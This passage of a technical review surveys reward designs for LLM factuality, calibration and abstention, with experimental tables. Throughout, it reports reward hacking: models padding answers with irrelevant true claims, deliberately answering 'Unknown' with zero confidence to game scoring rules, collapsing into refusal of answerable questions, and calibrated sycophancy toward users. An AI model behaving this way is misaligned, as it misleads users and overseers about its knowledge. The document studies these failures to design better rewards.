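| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

The "untrained" model had gone through ordinary post-training but none of the five methods. None of the methods improved on it substantially. FAITH has the highest precision on biographies only because its biographies are so short. Its supervised stage uses short reference answers, and after that stage the average biography fell from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO produced one other statistically significant gain, 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, but this gain disappears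 with a slightly larger K.

FactGRPO's large loss on TruthfulQA comes from supervised fine-tuning, not from rewarding claims. The model's accuracy had already fallen to 23.6 percent after fine-tuning, before it received any reward. Fine-tuning also made the model more willing to guess. It declined 41 percent of SimpleQA questions, compared with 81 percent for the untrained model, and was only half as accurate on the questions it attempted.

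For every method, the training stage after supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy on short questions by less than one percentage point and precision on long answers by less than three. The methods included some that train on fixed preference data and others that score new answers during training.

These results don't settle whether the methods work, because Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, with small adapters and often for much less time than the original researchers did. A method that needs 3,700 steps may well show no visible effect after 400. Lin and colleagues had designed FLAME specifically to avoid training a model on another source's knowledge, but Amatya and colleagues took their fine-tuning data for fact-seeking prompts from Llama 2 instead of the model they were training. All the tests used English prompts and one small model.

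Amatya and colleagues asked the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released material. Only FAITH's developers had replied by publication. They supplied some of the missing data and confirmed that they had lost one of the configurations.

The reproduction neither confirms nor refutes Chen and colleagues' 23-point gain. It does show that these methods don't reliably improve a model when other researchers apply them on a modest budget, and some of the problems it found were in the rewards themselves.

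### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues call a claim "filler" if it is supported but irrelevant to the prompt. When they asked a FactGRPO model about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said it wasn't sure it had any information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, named three well-known designers, and apologized again for knowing nothing about Suarez. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term.

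That model was trained without the relevance term, but adding it in a second run made no measurable difference. The size of the rewards helps explain why. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.73 from the precision term. Adding ten true but irrelevant statements raises this to 18/21 ≈ 0.86, a gain of 0.13. The relevance term is worth at most 0.1, so the padded answer earns a higher total reward even if the padding makes the judge reject it.

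About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler. This doesn't show that the reward caused the filler, because the other methods that produced long answers had rates at least as high, up to about 45 percent. The training run may have been too short for the model to learn to add filler. Amatya and colleagues did find that FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims, which gives the model an incentive to add more of them during longer training. Chen and colleagues' own experiments, with ten times as much training, suggest that filler does increase when the relevance term is missing.

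The rewards in other methods had different flaws. FAITH's reward model accepted any answer contained in the reference answer, so a fragment could count as correct. KnowRL's factual term looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so it had nothing to check on ordinary prompts. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME.

### How reliable the scores are

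The reward and the evaluation check claims in much the same way, so the same error can distort both. Amatya and colleagues found that varying the parts of their evaluation often changed the scores more than the choice of method did.

Checking biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points. FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the untrained model, now scored significantly above it. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did badly. When the same checker was run twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

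Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels, to decide whether the retrieved evidence supported each one. They agreed on 78 percent of the claims that both had labeled. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. For the other 35 percent of rejections, both thought the evidence did support the claim.

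VeriScore probably underestimates precision, which matters more when training models than when comparing them. Suppose a model writes ten true claims about an obscure chemist and the checker wrongly rejects three. The precision term is then 7/11 ≈ 0.64. Ten true claims about a famous chemist, all easy to verify, would score 10/11 ≈ 0.91. When a prompt allows both kinds of claim, training will favor the facts that are easiest to find online over those that best answer the question.

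A checker could remove irrelevant claims before counting, and Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are both relevant and supported. But their automatic relevance filter was too strict. When they checked its decisions by hand, 99 percent of the claims it kept were relevant, and only 55 percent of those it removed were irrelevant. A reward that used this filter would stop rewarding filler and would also ignore many facts that belong in the answer.

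*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups claims that mean the same thing and scores one representative from each group, so the model can't inflate the count by repeating a safe fact in different words. It also adjusts the weight of the factuality penalty based on how well the answer does on the medical task.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead bases the reward on a rubric of the information a good answer to each question should cover. It uses a reference document to build the rubric when one is available. For the flu patient, the rubric could require the answer to explain that antibiotics don't treat flu. Giving the date of Fleming's discovery would then earn nothing, and an answer that was entirely true but didn't correct the patient's mistake would lose credit. The method requires a sound rubric for every training question, and whoever writes the rubric must already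 know which mistake needs correcting.

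## Rewarding calibrated confidence

A reward for supported claims gives a claim the same credit whether the model was sure of it or guessing. Someone deciding whether to take leftover antibiotics would want to know if the model was guessing. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence, but the reward then has to encourage stated confidence that matches how often the model is right, and an ordinary reward model does nearly the opposite.

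### Reward models that prefer high numbers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. The researchers used RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers and an instruction to the prompt explaining that the scale ran from 0 to 10. They drew the numbers at random, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and 7 to 10 for high, so the numbers carried no information about the quality of the answers.

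Without confidence scores attached, the reward models usually scored the better answer higher than the worse one. But when two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence score, the models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer had a high one, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without confidence scores. Preference data rarely includes stated confidence, so these models probably had little chance to learn what a "9" should mean.

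Leng and colleagues tried two repairs, both named after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. PPO-M changes the reward model by training it further on answers with random numbers attached, using the loss

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(\text{better, high}) - r(\text{better, low})\big) - \log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(\text{worse, low}) - r(\text{worse, high})\big)$$

This loss falls as the reward model learns to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones.

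PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. Software removes the confidence line, gets the score r for the rest of the answer, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent scores. If the model's stated confidence is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy receives

$$r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(c - 0.5)$$

If the model stated 90 percent confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer that scores one point below loses 0.8.

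The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without reasoning first. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The calibration gap is the difference between stated confidence and success rate, averaged across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA gap | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA gap |
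|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 41.1% | 0.46 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 46.5% | 0.43 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 44.1% | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 47.0% | 0.40 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 44.6% | 0.35 |

The gap widened when the training prompts included a request for confidence and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies, but not under ordinary PPO. This suggests that the policy picks up the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores. Both repairs narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

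The two repairs did less to make the model's stated confidence informative. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. PPO-C scored 0.49 on TruthfulQA. Its lower confidence was more realistic on average but did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school math problems, which the model also had to answer without any working, it got only about one in ten right, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was still at least 0.80 with either repair.

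Neither repair needs an answer key, because both use preference as a stand-in for correctness. If raters preferred the answer that agreed with the flu patient, PPO-M would train the reward model to favor high confidence in that answer. The PPO-C formula is also linear in c, so a policy does best by stating full confidence when it expects to score above average and no confidence when it expects to score below. This moves the stated confidence in a sensible direction but doesn't make it a probability.

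### Scoring a stated probability

An answer key removes the dependence on raters, but the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't take stated confidence into account. A model with a 40 percent chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.4 whether it states 10 or 99 percent confidence. Its stated confidence may drift during training, but nothing ties it to the success rate. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained this way gave nearly all its answers 90 to 100 percent confidence. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the answers it gave 80 to 90 percent confidence were right only about 30 percent of the time.

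A proper scoring rule corrects this. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose the chance of being right is p and the model states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The number the model states affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

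The penalty must square the difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. If it used the plain distance instead, the average penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence. At p = 0.4 this is lowest at q = 0, so the model would do best by claiming that its answer is certainly wrong, even though it has a 40% chance of being right.

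A calibration penalty alone can't train a useful model. A model that has a 40% chance of being correct and states 40% confidence receives an average Brier penalty of 0.24, while a model that answers with gibberish and states zero confidence receives no penalty. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

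### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Their main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the usual point for a correct answer. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

and its average is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If a model has a 40 percent chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 on average, while stating 0.4 earns 0.16. A model that honestly states its chance of being right, p, earns p² on average, so it also earns more by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt earns on average if the model has any chance of being right.

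Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way with GRPO. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, discussed what might be wrong with the answer, then stated its confidence as a number. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs, and another on 15,000 math problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table shows performance on the kind of question used in training and average performance on five or six unfamiliar test sets.

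| Training questions | Reward | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: gap | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Math | None (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Math | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
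| Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR removed most of the miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, it roughly halved the calibration gap left by the right-or-wrong reward, but the remaining gap of 0.21 is large for someone relying on the model's stated confidence. Results also varied with the model. In a repeat on HotpotQA with the newer Qwen3-8B, the gap on familiar questions fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

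The improvement came mostly from the reward. Telling the right-or-wrong model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number only reduced its gap on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its gap from 0.03 to 0.09, but it also cut the average output from 249 tokens to 113, close to the right-or-wrong model's 92. A developer could therefore give up some calibration for shorter replies.

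A separate model can also estimate whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained one of the same size, and it matched RLCR's gap of 0.10 on math. It did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions, where the math version's gap was 0.33. It also requires running two large models instead of one.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The log loss is another proper scoring rule. If a model states confidence q, the log loss penalizes a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q), so stating the true probability again minimizes the expected penalty. But combining it with a point for correctness can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose.

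Suppose a model honestly states 10 percent confidence in its answer. Under the combined log reward, it receives 1 + ln 0.1 ≈ −1.30 if the answer is right and ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 if it is wrong, so a right answer scores more than a point lower than a wrong one. Under RLCR, the model receives 0.19 if the answer is right and −0.01 if it is wrong.

A bigger bonus for correctness doesn't fully solve this. At confidence q, the log score penalizes a right answer by ln((1 − q)/q) more than a wrong one. This difference grows without limit as q approaches zero, so it exceeds any fixed bonus when q is low enough. With the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so RLCR's one-point bonus is enough.

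The next table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under three reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0 under all three, so the model earns more by answering that way wherever the table entry is negative.

| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
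| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model earns more expected reward by giving up on any question it has less than a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. With log loss, the threshold is about 65 percent.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with the log loss, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time. Trained with the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4 percent of the time, with a gap of 0.02. But the log-loss version trained on HotpotQA didn't collapse, reaching 59.5 percent accuracy compared with 62.1 percent for RLCR, so the experiments left open whether the problem would appear outside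 toy tasks.

It does, according to *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which calls the behavior confidence reward hacking. The researchers trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), with rewards that depended on whether the answer was right and on the model's stated confidence. The table shows Qwen 2.5's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the passages needed to answer them.

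| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that stops trying to answer when it is unlikely to be right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues warn that selective hacking could go unnoticed, because a model's overall accuracy might still rise if it improves on easy questions but no longer tries to answer hard ones.

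The amount of hacking depended heavily on the questions. On difficult math problems, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to about zero. On the original HotpotQA, where the model had all the passages, they lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Developers can still use the log loss by giving it less weight. At a weight of about 0.19, an honest attempt gets a higher reward than a slightly worse one whenever its chance of success is above about half a percent, and Tan and colleagues saw no sign of hacking at this weight.

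### Choosing which error to punish more

Several rewards are highest on average when a model states the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. The Brier score penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points exactly as much as understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues constructed alternatives on either side of the Brier score and arranged them on a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident.

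The reward that penalizes overstated confidence most, called the Brier-log hybrid, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 95 percent confidence receives about −2.05. Another family of rewards penalizes overstatement less, and the right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalize it at all. The table, calculated from the formulas, shows how much average reward a model loses by misstating a true 60 percent chance of being right.

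| Reward | Lost by stating 80% | Lost by stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness − Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

A model that always found the best confidence number to state would behave the same under every reward in the table except the first. Real models don't always find it, and those trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end of the spectrum tended to state higher confidence relative to their accuracy. This trend held across most of the datasets and models, with an exception for Qwen 3 on difficult math, where many answers were in the wrong format. On one set of math problems, the Brier reward and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models.

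A developer of a medical chatbot might choose the hybrid, since false certainty about antibiotics does more harm than unnecessary doubt. But on a set of difficult math problems, the hybrid reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy on the easy portion from 53.1 to 33.1 percent, and accuracy on the rest was also much worse. This doesn't fit Tan and colleagues' description of accuracy as largely similar under their unhackable rewards and the right-or-wrong reward. The proof that a reward can't be hacked concerns which behavior earns the most reward, and doesn't guarantee that training will find that behavior.

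### The cost in accuracy

RLCR may reduce accuracy more than Damani and colleagues found. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the RLCR training on math problems and tested the models on a set of benchmarks, some of them harder. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8 percent with RLCR, about two points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 scored 52.1 percent with RLCR and 59.5 percent with the right-or-wrong reward.

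The paper's own method, RL-ARC, has the model report a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the two numbers move apart. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. For the Llama model, this recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 56.7 percent. The gap on familiar questions was 0.25, compared with 0.29 for RLCR, and the gap on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

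Some of the improvement in calibration may come from a general push toward lower stated confidence. RL-ARC adds penalties to a reward that was already proper, and the model can reduce them by stating less confidence than it has. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 40 percent chance of being right would do best by stating about 32 percent. This is a bias in principle, but it could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. Lee and Lee compared the methods only on small models, and their accuracy figures for RLCR don't show whether longer training would have eliminated the difference.

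### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score can cover a short answer, but a page of medical advice contains some claims that are much more certain than others. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a score to each sentence. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the reward uses log loss to compare each score with a judge's verdict on whether the sentence is factually correct.

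On its own, a reward like this favors safe sentences. If the model is certain that a virus causes flu, it can say so with full confidence and lose nothing. If it is 70 percent sure of a more useful fact, such as how long this patient's symptoms will last, and reports that confidence honestly, it loses 0.61 on average. It could avoid that loss by leaving the sentence out. The reward therefore needs another term for informativeness, which is hard to get right, as the factuality experiments showed when they produced answers padded with true but irrelevant claims.

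In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) called a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers could make calibrated predictions about related questions. They chose this definition because people seldom attach a percentage to every sentence and may understand "probably" in different ways. The researchers first taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to include phrases such as "I am certain that" or an estimated percentage. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which saw the model's text and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a question. The model's reward depended on how good those probabilities were.

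Suppose a reader is undecided about whether antibiotics shorten flu. A vague answer that leaves the reader at 50 percent has a log loss of 0.69, while one that moves the reader to 95 percent confidence in the correct answer has a log loss of 0.05. Padding doesn't lower the loss, because it tells the reader nothing about the question. In tests, simulated and human readers made better-calibrated predictions from the trained model's answers than from those of models trained for factuality, with comparable accuracy.

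The method still needs questions with known answers, and it relies on a simulated reader, which may respond differently from a real one. For example, someone convinced that antibiotics cured last year's flu may not revise that belief after reading "I am fairly sure they don't help" the way a simulated reader would.

### Useless or sycophantic, but calibrated

A model that states 40 percent confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated and still of little use. RLCR gives a higher reward when the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being right on each question. If that chance is 20 percent on half the questions and 60 percent on the rest, always stating 40 percent earns 0.16 on average, while stating 20 and 60 percent where they apply earns 0.20.

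In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the RLCR model spread its answers over the whole range of confidence. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the right-or-wrong model. This means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about seven times in ten, which is informative but leaves many confident mistakes. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than under a plain majority vote. A system can also use low confidence as a reason to decline to answer.

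A model can have a small calibration gap even when its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated because its stated confidence was 85 to 100 percent on every question and it was right about 90 percent of the time. The gap therefore means little without the AUROC and the accuracy.

A calibrated model can also be sycophantic. Suppose users state an opinion with each question and are right 70 percent of the time. A model that always repeats the user's opinion and claims 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. It would tell the flu patient, with 70 percent confidence, that antibiotics work. That answer is false, but the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy across all questions.

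RLCR would give this model an average reward of 0.49 per question. A model that worked out the answer itself, was right 90 percent of the time and stated 90 percent confidence would get 0.81, so the reward favors answering independently if the model knows more than its users. If it doesn't, the best it can do is repeat their opinion. Their opinion is real evidence in that case, but the model could learn a habit of repeating it and carry that habit over to questions where it knows better.

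The calibration experiments described here used ordinary test questions, with no user pressing for a particular answer, so they don't show how a model's stated confidence changes under pressure. A model might keep telling the patient that antibiotics don't treat flu but lower its confidence from 95 percent to 60 because the patient disagrees. An evaluator who asks the question with and without the patient's claim would miss this change unless they compared the stated confidence as well as the answers.

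The order of training also matters. If a developer calibrates a model against an answer key and then finishes with ordinary preference training, that last stage may reintroduce a reward model like those Leng and colleagues tested, which gives a higher score to "Confidence: 9" regardless of the answer above it.

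## Rewarding abstention

A model that can estimate its chance of being right can use that estimate to decide whether to answer. If a patient will act on whatever the model tells him, "I don't know" may be safer than a wrong answer labeled "40 percent confident". But a reward based only on whether the answer is right gives the model no incentive to abstain, because abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

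### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented facts partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

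Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer is worth 0. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

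OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account of the same argument, gives an example from the SimpleQA test. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but deducting 0.05 points for each error would reverse the order.

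Kalai and colleagues expect extra hallucination tests to help little, because the main tests would still reward guessing. They want the main tests to deduct points for errors, so that an honest "I don't know" no longer counts as a failure.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering. It should answer only if this is more than 0, which means

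$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The table applies the rule to a question that the model gets right 60 percent of the time.

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | over 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 1.5 | over 60% | 0 | Either |
| 3 | over 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so the model needs to be right more than three times as often as it is wrong to earn a positive total score.

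If the flu question had an answer key, both corrections would score 1, agreeing with the patient would score −λ, and "I'm not sure" would score 0. A model that knows the answer therefore can't gain by pretending to be unsure to avoid an argument. The penalties on agreement discussed earlier don't discourage this, because they score evasion and correction the same.

A model can't apply the threshold unless it is given λ. In a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*, Kalai and his co-authors propose "open rubric" evaluations, which state the penalty for an error in advance. The same question could then appear with a penalty of 1 or 3, and a model with 60 percent confidence in its answer should answer only when the penalty is 1.

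Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Published critics of the remedy accept its arithmetic. Their objections concern what happens when developers use such a score as a training reward, because training isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for a reward, even when that policy is known.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

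The binary and ternary rewards train the model differently because GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average. GRPO divides the gap by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose a group contains one invented fact and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward, both earn −1 and have an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the ternary reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the invention −1.

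If the group also contains a right answer, the binary reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering incorrectly. The next table shows this for groups of four.

| Answers in the group | Advantage of abstaining, binary reward | Advantage of abstaining, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 abstention, 1 right, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 1 abstention, 2 right, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |
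| 1 abstention, 3 right | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The binary reward never encourages abstention, while the ternary reward does so whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. That condition matches the 50 percent threshold for a penalty of 1.

The researchers trained several models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four sets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

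| Documents | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None (original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| No | None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary results support Kalai and colleagues' central claim, since rewarding only right answers almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward cut errors by more than half in both settings. With documents, it also produced more right answers than the original model, though fewer than the binary reward. Without documents, accuracy fell by about one point for this model and by about four for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

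The added abstentions were mostly appropriate. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while some of the other methods answered nearly all of them wrong. The improvement on CRAG also held when three different language models served as judge.

When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a rule-based checker, the trained model declined to answer almost every question. Its error rate was only 3.6 percent, but the reported scores imply that it got no questions right. A checker of this kind may reject correct answers because of their wording, so abstaining could earn more reward on average than answering, even when the model knows the answer.

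### Collapse into refusal

The ternary reward can also fail with a better grader. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a language model as judge. Accuracy dropped early in training. In the run with the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned 0, so every advantage was 0 and GRPO had no reward signal to train the model on.

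The researchers found that, early in training, most groups that mixed abstentions with other responses contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining has a positive advantage in any such group if it earns more than a wrong answer, even if its reward is small. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has had much chance to learn which questions it could answer.

KARL, their alternative, adjusts the reward to what the model seems to know at that point in training. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers earn 1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. TruthRL's researchers had earlier labeled the questions that the model failed in all 256 attempts before training, and rewarded abstention on those. It didn't help, and they suspected that the labels went out of date as the model changed. KARL avoids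 this by checking each group during training.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and half use a simple reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model practices answering. In the second, all the questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
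|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | None (original model) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Right or wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | None (original model) | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Right or wrong | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
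| Qwen2.5 (7B) | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

For both models, KARL beats the ternary reward on Gao and colleagues' reliability score, which comes from earlier work and penalizes excessive caution as well as errors. The comparison is less one-sided under a stated penalty for errors. With Llama, KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones than the ternary reward, so it scores higher unless the penalty for an error is above 1.5. With Qwen, KARL adds more errors than right answers, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.75.

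KARL also has no setting for how heavily to penalize errors. If a model gets a question right 20 percent of the time and answers it eight times, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one answer is right. In a group with a right answer, an abstention would earn the same −1 as an error, so guessing can't score lower than abstaining. A developer who wanted the model to answer only when it was more than 75 percent confident couldn't set that threshold with this reward.

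The simple reward in the first stage must also be used sparingly. When Gao and colleagues used it for all the questions, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never started again in the second stage, because reinforcement learning can't encourage a response that the model never gives. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, had the same problem with a 2-billion-parameter model on hard math problems. The model said "I don't know" only 0.03 percent of the time before training, and after reinforcement learning alone it never abstained.

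### Why the KL penalty doesn't stop the collapse

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the KL penalty may not prevent a slide into total refusal.

They suppose that a single number v controls whether the model answers a question. The chance of answering is a = sigmoid(v), and m = p − λ(1 − p) is the average score for doing so. Training then changes v at a rate proportional to

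$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where v₀ is the original model's value and β is the usual KL coefficient. The term m is the push from the reward, and β(v − v₀) is the pull back toward the original model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. As the model approaches total refusal, the reward and the KL penalty therefore lose their influence together.

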